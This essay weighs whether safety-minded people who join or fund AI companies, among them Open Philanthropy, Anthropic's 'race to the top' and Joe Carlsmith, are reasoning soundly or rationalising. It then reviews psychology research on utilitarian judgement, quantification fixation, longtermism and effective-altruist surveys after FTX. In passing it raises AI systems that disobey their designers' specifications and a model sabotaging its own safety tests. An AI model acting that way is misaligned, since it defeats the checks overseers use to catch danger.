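Some evidence suggests that safety researchers need to be near the frontier of AI development. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, which universities can't match. But some company employees said they had access to few more resources than academics do, so a job at an AI company doesn't guarantee the resources that are supposed to justify taking it.

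### A seat on OpenAI's board

Open Philanthropy acted on a version of this argument in March 2017, when it recommended a three-year, $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, was to oversee its work on safety and governance.

Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the grant's benefit to come from this partnership rather than from how OpenAI spent the money. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. That was a good forecast. It also planned to ask later whether the partnership had changed anything OpenAI did, and whether OpenAI was a significant force for reducing the danger. But its published reasoning included no estimate of how much the grant might speed up the race.

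The same document disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for disclosing this. But the people who had to judge whether OpenAI was good for the world had friends who worked there, and most of us would find it hard to tell a housemate that his work endangers humanity.

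That April, in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, a critic raised another worry, that someone deciding a year later how to help with AI safety might see the grant and assume OpenAI was a safe choice. One commenter couldn't think of anyone who reasoned like that. The critic replied that the worry was about people who hadn't yet thought about the subject.

It is hard to say what the seat achieved. According to a later account on the Effective Altruism Forum, Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety, and OpenAI didn't need the grant to survive. If so, the money probably did little to speed up AI, but OpenAI also had little reason to give up much in return for it. Later events showed that a board seat gave much less control over a leading AI company than its formal powers suggested. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Two years later the directors fired Sam Altman,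 who was back within five days, and three of the four who had voted to remove him lost their seats.

### Anthropic and the race to the top

Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021 with several colleagues who had also left OpenAI. Many had worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that made OpenAI a leader in AI. Early investors included Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who has long funded work on existential risk. FTX later bought $500 million of non-voting shares.

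Tallinn has described his policy as roughly "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He thinks AI would have advanced about as fast without his money, but he grants that the criticism is fair if an investor should choose as though deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. This is a large concession, because a hundred worried investors could each decide to invest on the grounds that their own money makes no difference, and together they could make AI advance faster.

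*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives the fullest statement of Anthropic's reasoning. Amodei calls it a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company shows that responsible practices are possible and its rivals then copy them. For example, when a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

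He also admits "a real tension" in the plan. Anthropic's example works better if the company leads, but leading also accelerates the field. The argument therefore works only if Anthropic has a large effect on safety and a much smaller one on the field's speed. Both could be true, but people building AI should be wary of believing both, since each belief makes their work look better.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic is drawing others into two races, one towards good practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks even the best current practices are "woefully inadequate", so winning the first race doesn't make up for the race towards superintelligence. He also points out that, by Amodei's account, a company can set an example from second place. If second place would do nearly as well, safety can't be the main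 reason to stay in front.

Part of the disagreement is about how much extra time is worth. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that one or two more years before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. On that view, a company that gets AI to those levels a year sooner does serious harm. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much. He compares studying them to doing human psychology on bacteria. He may be right about the research, but governments could have used another year to write laws and negotiate, which didn't require advanced models.

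### Joe Carlsmith's decision

Carlsmith, who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5% in 2021, left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025 to help design the character of its AI system, Claude. When he published his reasons, he thought there was a double-digit chance that the technology being built by companies like Anthropic would destroy humanity's entire future. He wrote that no company had an adequate plan for superintelligence, and that a wiser world wouldn't allow any of them to build it yet. In his view, the only acceptable reason to try is that someone else will do it otherwise.

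He expected Anthropic to do more good than harm, mainly because a leading company can study dangerous behaviour in the newest models, show the public what it finds and support regulation, but he was less sure of this than he wanted to be. He also distrusted any version of the argument that relied on Anthropic doing these things at a large cost to its business. I think this reservation makes the argument much weaker, because a careful company differs most from an ordinary one when caution is expensive.

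Carlsmith added that even if Anthropic did harm overall, his own work there could still do good. This resembles the case for becoming a less brutal camp guard, except that a safety researcher is trying to prevent the harm rather than do slightly less of it. He also acknowledged a more practical objection. Claude's designers can write that it must never try to take over the world, but most of the danger may come from AI systems that don't follow what their designers wrote.

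Readers objected most to Carlsmith's accepting shares in the company. One asked why someone who would help decide how a powerful AI behaves should stand to lose a fortune if he found it was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed the conflict was real. He decided to take the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own freedom and his family. He also decided to manage his finances so that he could afford to leave.

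Another Anthropic employee said that the value of their shares hardly affected their judgement, and that they had never noticed it influencing them when they argued for something expensive. A reader replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, a point Yudkowsky also makes in his warning about self-deception. The employee conceded that outsiders had good reason to be doubtful, but thought friends, status and the wish to belong were stronger influences than money. That seems likely, but giving up the shares would not remove those influences.

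A critic complained that Carlsmith had hardly considered working against the companies, for example by campaigning for a treaty. He had argued that the world needs both safety research and restraint, and that people inside a company can promote both. But the complaint has some merit. Someone who thinks that no company should be doing this could be unusually persuasive from outside, and Carlsmith accepted that working inside might make him speak less freely. He kept the right to publish on AI without Anthropic's approval, except about his own work there, and said that if he couldn't write as he wanted, he would see this as a strong reason to leave.

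He did take one useful precaution by publishing his views before he started, so other people can see whether those views change in a direction that suits his employer.

### Money after the share sale

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and critics immediately turned to the effective altruism movement's finances. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Connor Williams (2026) argues that effective altruists have grown too close to the AI companies and too open to handing the future over to AI. He wants humanists to take the lead instead.

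Even if the movement cut every tie to the industry, it could still include people who would be content for happier digital minds to replace us. For them, "making AI safe" might not mean keeping humans in charge. Carlsmith is not one of them, as he counts the disempowerment of humanity as a catastrophe, but the possibility is a reason to ask any safety researcher what they are trying to protect.

Jacob Davis writes in Jacobin that Coefficient Giving made about $840 million in grants in 2025. By his count, nearly $490 million (58%) went to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million (18%) went to global health and development. Davis took the figures from a public database of grants rather than the foundation's own accounts, so they may not match its categories exactly.

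The figures also cover only 2025. In July 2026 the foundation raised its 2026 allocation for GiveWell's recommendations to $1 billion, more than Davis's total for all its grants in 2025. His claim that AI safety has come to dominate the movement's giving fits 2025 but probably won't fit 2026.

Davis says that Anthropic opened its share offering at around $1.5 trillion, which is consistent with the Associated Press report that the shares rose 17% on their first day, to a value of roughly $1.75 trillion. He also uses the figure to argue that AI safety is no longer neglected, but this argument is weaker. The value of Anthropic's shares reflects the profits investors expect from selling AI, and shows almost nothing about how much anyone spends on making it safe.

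His better point is that several kinds of safety research, including training models on human feedback, have also improved the models' performance. A funder of such work may be helping the companies build stronger AI while believing the money only reduces the danger.

The share sale gives the movement a much larger interest in Anthropic's success. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven founders say they will give away 80% of theirs. At the offer price, 5% of the company is worth about $75 billion, nearly 90 times what Davis says Coefficient Giving granted in 2025. Much of this money may go to causes unrelated to effective altruism, but many of the movement's charities will hope to receive some of it.

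Giving the shares away doesn't remove the conflict of interest. If delaying a dangerous model cut Anthropic's share price by 10%, the company's pledge alone would lose $7.5 billion in value. An employee with no interest in luxury might still hesitate to delay the model because that money could have bought malaria nets. This motive is harder to notice than ordinary greed. One employee who had pledged half their shares to charity pointed out that they would have nearly the same altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed even if they owned no shares, because their colleagues had pledged so much more.

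The same problem extends to people who have never worked at Anthropic. A charity that hopes for a donation from Anthropic's staff has a reason not to call for the company to close. Karnofsky, who later married Daniela Amodei and went to work at Anthropic, has disclosed that she owns a significant stake in it. Knowing this helps readers discount what he says, but they still can't tell how much to discount it.

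This evidence does not show that anyone has changed their mind for money. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be struggling to balance safety with the race for customers as they prepared to sell shares. Executives at both companies denied that safety and capability inherently conflict, and said that more powerful models seem better at doing what users intend.

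### What six weeks can buy

Anthropic can point to its published research on how its models misbehave and its detailed reports on the risks they pose. It has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get roughly the same access as employees so they can check whether it follows its safety rules.

At the end of November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and better protection against theft of the model, and was not responding to any incident. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

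Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modeled the delay and estimated that it would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland (2026) describes the model in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay has so little effect because the company's other research continues while the training run waits.

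Although the six-week wait would produce only three days of delay, Amodei's main reason for it was to improve security and alignment. Six weeks of that work could be worthwhile even if dangerous AI arrived no later. Anthropic also announced, as an experiment, that it would wait 14 days before using each new leading model to improve later ones. This measure attracted less attention, but Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept it up, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four, both longer than the delay from the six-week wait.

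In the same month METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published the findings of an 11-week study inside Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI's help with research.

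This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic slowing down, although Amodei had given the acceleration as his first reason for wanting to. The public can't examine most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed a majority of what METR had found most informative, because the details could help other developers go faster. The removal is consistent with both concern for safety and a desire to protect Anthropic's lead.

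An earlier gap between what the company knew and what it published is harder to excuse. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers of the public report got the more reassuring version. They found out because Anthropic had let METR read the private version and publish its criticism, which few companies would do.

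Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating. If negotiations fail and China is determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they can without falling behind. This fallback is quite close to Anthropic's argument, and he and Amodei disagree mainly about whether governments should first make a serious attempt to stop everyone's AI research.

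### The charge against campaigners for a pause

People who work with the companies complain in turn that campaigners for a pause excuse misleading politics because so much is at stake. In *What Deontological Bars?*, Alexander writes that winning elections might involve alliances with Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders, support from neighbours who simply don't want a data centre nearby, short videos by influencers trained by campaigners, and slogans that nobody on LessWrong would defend. He thinks campaigners are probably fine as long as they behave no worse than their opponents, which is a low standard.

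Amodei (2026) made a similar complaint in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published that January, before he called for a slowdown. He says some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024 and demanded extreme actions without the evidence to justify them.

Others suspect an organised campaign. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), published in the Stanford Review, a conservative student paper, describes a premeditated effort to win public support for a slowdown through a network of political committees, foundations and research groups. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) says that Coxon had feared AI for years before he joined OpenAI and then Anthropic, and was not an ordinary programmer who became frightened by his work. Goertzel also says that Coxon's friends helped to publicise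 his resignation.

Coordinating an announcement isn't deception, though, and every political campaign does it. Goertzel concedes that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt, and Coxon left two months before he would have received his shares, which is better evidence of sincerity than anything he wrote. Fortune (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. If readers thought he had only just become afraid, they were misled about something relevant, but that is a much smaller fault than lying about the danger.

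Campaigners would deserve the more serious charge if they said things they didn't believe. Someone who privately puts the risk of extinction at 10% but tells a rally it is certain is using the importance of winning to excuse a lie, much as an AI developer might use it to excuse a reckless product. But other people can check a false statement today, whereas they would have to wait years to check whether a careful company made AI safer.

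### Telling a sound argument from a rationalisation

People who build AI in order to make it safer should be able to say what would make them stop. Karnofsky, speaking only for himself, told an interviewer that he would halt development in an extreme case, if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, he said, the decision would depend on what stopping would achieve, which is a difficult political judgement. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't say what would convince it.

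These answers are reasonable, since stopping may achieve little if everyone else continues. But they leave the decision to people who gain from carrying on. Anthropic could instead publish a list of events that would make it stop, such as a model sabotaging its own safety tests, and let outside evaluators decide when one has occurred. If the company then stopped at great cost, that would be strong evidence that its argument was sincere. If it found a reason to change the list instead of stopping, critics could fairly call the argument a rationalisation.

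The claim that Anthropic sets an example for its rivals is easier to test now. If the race to the top works, rivals should adopt safety practices soon after Anthropic does, and people who worked at those companies should be able to confirm that its example was the reason. If rivals copy just as many safety practices from universities and non-profits, Anthropic's position at the frontier explains little of their behavior. If they copy Anthropic's products quickly but its precautions slowly, Anthropic is mostly speeding up their AI development.

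Someone who builds AI only because others would do it anyway should welcome an enforceable treaty that stopped everyone, and be willing to work for one. Carlsmith says he supports this kind of restraint. Amodei wants laws that let governments block dangerous models, and seeks cooperation with China, but he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of the benefits that AI would bring. The argument that someone will build it anyway is therefore only part of his reason, and he would need to defend building AI even if everyone else had agreed to stop.

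Researchers could study how working at an AI company affects people's views of AI's danger. They could ask people who receive job offers from these companies to write down their estimates of the danger and checkable forecasts for the next two years, then compare those who accept with those who decline. If employees become less worried and their forecasts become more accurate, they have probably learned something. If they become less worried as their shares gain value, but forecast no better than those who declined, the more likely explanation is the influence of their shares or colleagues.

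## What experiments and surveys show about such reasoners

Psychologists and pollsters have studied these ways of reasoning more systematically than individual cases allow. Most of their evidence concerns what people say they believe rather than what they do.

### Willingness to sacrifice one person for many

Psychologists have usually measured utilitarian thinking with imaginary dilemmas, such as whether to push one person in front of a train to save five. In 2011 Daniel Bartels and David Pizarro found that people who approved of such sacrifices scored higher on measures of antisocial personality. *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* describes their result and reports that people who approved also tended to show less concern for others' suffering. If this applied to effective altruists, the movement might be attracting people who don't much mind hurting others.

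The link between psychopathic traits and approval of such sacrifices is weak, though. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn and colleagues (2018) gave 208 students ten dilemmas and a test of psychopathic traits, which included a statement about not being concerned about life's losers. The correlation was 0.24, which means psychopathic traits accounted for about 6% of the differences in how much students approved of the sacrifices. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites a meta-analysis that also found only a small relationship between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgements.

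Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) reported a more worrying result for the movement in *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*. People who approved of sacrificing one person to save many were also more lenient towards wrongdoing in business, and psychopathic traits didn't fully explain this. The researchers concluded that these "utilitarian" answers come partly from a general antisocial tendency. But the participants were judging other people's misconduct, not deciding whether to commit any, and probably few of them were utilitarians in the philosophical sense.

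The dilemmas also leave out the part of utilitarianism that makes people give money away. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane and colleagues, 2018) therefore proposed a questionnaire with two separate scores. Five statements measure impartial beneficence, which is concern for everyone's good regardless of who they are. One is that it is wrong to keep money you don't really need if it could do others a great deal of good. Four more measure acceptance of instrumental harm, such as harming an innocent person when this is necessary to help several others. Only a tiny minority of the public scores high on both.

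Mihailov (2021) objects in *Measuring Impartial Beneficence* that a follower of Kant could also agree with the statements about beneficence, so a high score on them doesn't make someone a utilitarian. This is a fair criticism of the questionnaire's name, but it makes the separate scores more useful here, because a person can care about distant strangers as much as any effective altruist does and still refuse to harm anyone for their sake.

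### Where effective altruists score

In *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) gave the questionnaire to 119 effective altruists, 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger, and 176 members of the public. Donating a kidney to a stranger is extremely impartial, so the donors show what strong altruism looks like without effective altruism's philosophy.

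| | Effective altruists, compared with the public | Organ donors, compared with the public |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial beneficence | Highest of the three groups | Higher |
| Acceptance of instrumental harm | Higher by 0.96 standard deviations | Not higher |
| Concern for strangers and outsiders | Higher | Higher |
| Concern for friends and family | Lower | About the same |
| Importance of reciprocity and property rights | Lower | About the same |

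A gap of 0.96 standard deviations is large. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average effective altruist accepts instrumental harm more readily than about 83% of the public. Many of the movement's founding texts explicitly reject instrumental harm, so its members seem to be more utilitarian than its official position. The donors scored even lower than the public, which shows that people can be extremely generous to strangers without readily accepting instrumental harm.

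The result needs confirming, partly because Law and colleagues hadn't predicted it. They recruited effective altruists through the movement's forums and Peter Singer's Twitter account, and excluded 87 of the 206 who finished the survey for failing attention checks or sharing an internet address. The effective altruists were mostly men. The comparison group was partly chosen to match the organ donors, who were mostly women, so some of the gap may reflect sex rather than philosophy.

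*Who gives?* (Wilks, McCurdy and Bloom, 2023) reports a similar result for people who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge to donate at least 10% of their income. Among the study's 536 participants, those who had taken the pledge scored higher on both kinds of utilitarianism than a comparison group from the same countries. Law and colleagues, however, describe this earlier evidence on instrumental harm as only suggestive.

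Neither study suggests that these people are callous. Those who had taken the pledge were better than others at recognising fear in a face, and tentative evidence suggested they were less keen on some groups dominating others. Law and colleagues found that effective altruists had more concern than the public for stigmatised people, outsiders and even villains. They probably accept harm for a different reason from the people in the earlier studies, who cared less about others in general. Yudkowsky and Karnofsky worried about people who sincerely want to do good, and these results fit that worry better than they fit the idea that the movement attracts psychopaths.

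The questionnaire can't measure how dangerous the attitude is, because it stipulates that the harm is *necessary*. Yudkowsky's "reflective consequentialist" might agree that harming one innocent person would then be right, but never trust a human who claimed to have found such a case. A naive consequentialist would give the same answer and might act on it. Law and colleagues add that some effective altruists may agree with these statements to show that they are good consequentialists, without intending to act that way.

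### Mice in a laboratory

Bostyn and colleagues tested whether such answers predict behaviour by giving the students what looked like a real dilemma. One or two weeks after answering the ten imaginary dilemmas, each student came alone to a laboratory and saw an electric shock machine connected to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the machine would give the five mice a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. The machine never delivered a shock, but only 12 students said afterwards that they had been certain it wouldn't.

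Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16% did not press the button. Another 83 students only read a description of the experiment, and 34% of them said they would not press it. Students were therefore more willing to sacrifice the single mouse when they thought it was real than when they imagined it.

The students' approval of sacrifice in the ten dilemmas predicted what they said they would do about imaginary mice, but not what they did with real ones. Their levels of empathy and psychopathic traits didn't predict what they did with the real mice either. However, students who had approved of sacrifice had fewer doubts about what they did and were less uncomfortable doing it.

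This is weaker evidence of a gap between principles and conduct than it first appears. The odds ratio, which measures the strength of a link and equals 1 when there is none, was 2.14 for the imaginary mice and 1.35 for the real ones. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, a reply to critics, Bostyn and Roets (2019) calculated that the laboratory version had an 80% chance of detecting a ratio of 1.74, so it would probably have detected a strong link but could easily have missed one as weak as 1.35. Given the sample sizes, the difference between the two ratios could also be due to chance. And because 84% of the students pressed the button, there were few refusals to analyze.

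The choice also had little in common with fraud. The students had 20 seconds to decide, an experimenter was in the room, and they gained nothing either way. A 2012 experiment by Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues, which Bostyn and colleagues discuss, is closer to what happened at FTX. People were more willing to hurt somebody for money when the money and the harm seemed real than when they imagined the choice. If that holds more widely, people who say they would never profit from harming others may be wrong about themselves, whatever moral theory they accept.

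Law and colleagues found a similar gap among effective altruists. Each participant made 16 choices between a charity that would do more good and one that would do less, knowing that one choice, picked at random, would decide where a real dollar went. Those who believed most strongly in impartial beneficence were no more likely than the others to pick the more effective charity. The strength of this belief also didn't predict how much money or time participants said they gave to charity in general.

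We should therefore be wary of explaining someone's crimes by his principles. Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried saw no good justification for a rule against stealing, but many people who say the same thing would never steal a customer's deposit. Because people's behaviour can differ from their stated principles, defenders also can't prove that a movement is safe by pointing out that its members reject the idea that the ends justify the means. Still, principles sometimes change behaviour. For example, people who give away a tenth of their income every year have had much longer than 20 seconds to think about it, and they are acting on a principle.

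### When only one side of a choice has a number

Effective altruists use numbers to compare options, and even accurate numbers can distort a comparison. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments with more than 23,000 people. In one, a thousand people chose between a cheap hotel and a better but more expensive one. When the ratings appeared as numbers and the prices as rows of dollar signs, 51.6% chose the better hotel. When the prices appeared as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars, 33.0% did. The researchers call this effect "quantification fixation".

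Another experiment shows how the distortion works. Two thousand people imagined they were managers choosing which of two software engineers to promote. One engineer was more likely to advance through the company, and the other to stay. Participants saw each likelihood either as a percentage or in words, with a key that translated between the two, so "almost certain" meant 95%.

| What participants saw as a percentage | Share who chose the engineer more likely to advance |
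|---|---|
| Neither likelihood | 32.7% |
| Both likelihoods | 27.9% |
| Only the likelihood of advancing | 44.2% |
| Only the likelihood of staying | 21.8% |

People chose in much the same way whether both likelihoods were in words or both were in numbers. When only one was a number, they gave it more weight, so their choices shifted even though the information was the same. Chang and colleagues think this happens because numbers are easier to compare.

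Mistakes of this kind can cost money. In a third experiment, people hired one of two real workers and earned five cents for each trivia question the worker got right. They saw each worker's results on a maths game and a game about angles. The maths score predicted trivia performance better, but people gave more weight to whichever score was shown as a number. Those who saw the angles score as a number earned 6% less.

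Explicit estimates of good and harm often put a number on only one side. Suppose the director of a virus laboratory writes that the research will save 1,000 expected lives, and adds that people in the nearby town have never agreed to the risk. Even though the director mentions the town, the number is likely to count for more than it should. A donor faces the same problem when one charity reports $5,500 per life saved and another explains in words how it hopes to change an unjust law. This gives some support to Crary's worry that effective altruists neglect whatever they can't measure.

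People who felt comfortable with numbers showed the effect more strongly, but skill with numbers made no difference. Rationalists and effective altruists are presumably more comfortable with numbers than most people, so they may be especially prone to it. However, the participants were members of the public making quick choices about things like hotels, and someone who compares charities for a living may have learned to correct for the effect. The experiments also gave equal information about each option, whereas a real charity may have a number because somebody ran a careful trial. In that case, it deserves more weight than a charity with only a good story.

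The remedy may be to use more numbers rather than fewer. Chappell, who thinks people can put numbers on values of every kind, could point out that people chose much the same way when both likelihoods were percentages as when both were in words. But that remedy depends on both numbers being sound. If the director invents a figure for the townspeople's lack of consent, it may be meaningless even though it is as easy to compare as the others. Chicago Booth's *To sway someone's decision, use numbers* passes on the researchers' simpler suggestion to stress how *large* a consideration is when you can't quantify it.

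Quantification fixation may also affect arguments about the far future. A figure like 10²⁴ future people is hard to forget, while the main objection, that nobody knows how our actions will affect those people, is usually made in words. Chang and colleagues found that the fixation was weaker when numbers were hard to process, such as a score written as 23/92 instead of 25/100. It might also be weaker here, because few people can picture 10²⁴ of anything.

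### Does the far future crowd out the present?

Many critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI threatening humanity's existence. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated how likely various effects of AI were and how much they would matter.

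Reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It didn't consistently reduce their concern about present harms, which they still rated as more likely than existential ones. In the first experiment, it also made them think AI was slightly more capable of causing present harms.

One result did favor the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and it didn't reappear in the larger third experiment.

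These results are good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that a frightening headline makes readers forget about other harms. They are much weaker evidence about people who have thought about extinction every day for ten years. Participants could also give both kinds of harm a high rating, whereas a foundation has to divide a limited budget, and a researcher who spends a career on superintelligence can't also spend it on biased hiring software. The critics' better argument is about money and careers, which the experiments didn't measure.

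According to Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2024), roughly a quarter of Americans agree very strongly with longtermist ideas. *Caring for present and future generations alike* (Syropoulos, Law and Young, 2024) reports six studies with 4,032 people, in which those who agreed most also cared more than others about people alive today, including people outside their own group. So concern for future people doesn't seem to leave less sympathy for present ones. But these "longtermists" are members of the public who scored high on a scale, and most of them have probably never compared bednets with AI safety. It is also much easier to agree that future people matter than to accept that they matter more than almost everything else.

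### What effective altruists thought after FTX

In December 2022, a month after FTX collapsed, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,312 effective altruists how the collapse had affected their views (*FTX Community Response Survey Results*).

| Did the crisis give you concerns about… | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| the movement's central organisations? | 58% |
| its community and norms? | 55% |
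| the leaders of those organisations? | 48% |
| its principles or philosophy? | 25% |

Members mostly blamed people and institutions rather than ideas. About 31% said they had lost substantial trust in the movement's leaders or public figures. Average satisfaction with the community fell by only about half a point. 47% thought the community had responded well so far, while 21% disagreed.

The people who gave the highest priority to longtermist causes were less concerned than others about everything on the list, including the philosophy, and trusted some of the central organisations more. Critics could see this as a blind spot, because Bankman-Fried had funded longtermist projects and had justified himself in terms that longtermists often use. But longtermists may have known the philosophy well enough to see that fraud didn't follow from it. The survey doesn't show whether they were less concerned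 for good reason or because it was more comfortable.

The survey also couldn't reach people who had already left in disgust, and most respondents were at least moderately involved. It may therefore understate how many people lost faith in the ideas, although the angriest people may also have been the most eager to answer.

The unease persisted in March 2024, when Rethink Priorities' follow-up, *Updates on community health survey results*, found that 46% of respondents wanted the community to change more than it already had because of FTX, while 26% disagreed. About 41% thought the movement had a leadership vacuum, and trust in its main organisations had fallen slightly further. Many members evidently didn't think new boards and statements of regret had settled the matter, although a survey of their opinions can't show whether their conduct had improved.

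### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares how often effective altruists or rationalists commit fraud, violence or other serious wrongs with how often similar people do. Such a comparison would be hard to make. Suppose 1% of people with similar jobs and education commit a serious fraud at some point, and 2% of effective altruists do. Researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is nearly twenty times as many effective altruists as Law and colleagues had. Researchers would also need a way to find undetected frauds.

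A smaller experiment could test part of the critics' charge. Researchers could ask 119 people to roll a die in private and pay them whenever they report a six. Individual lies would go undetected, but an honest group should report about 20 sixes, so if they reported 50, some of them would almost certainly be lying. The researchers could then repeat the game with the winnings going to malaria nets. If effective altruists were as honest as other people when playing for themselves but reported many more sixes than others when playing for the nets, that would be direct evidence that a good cause makes them more willing to cheat.
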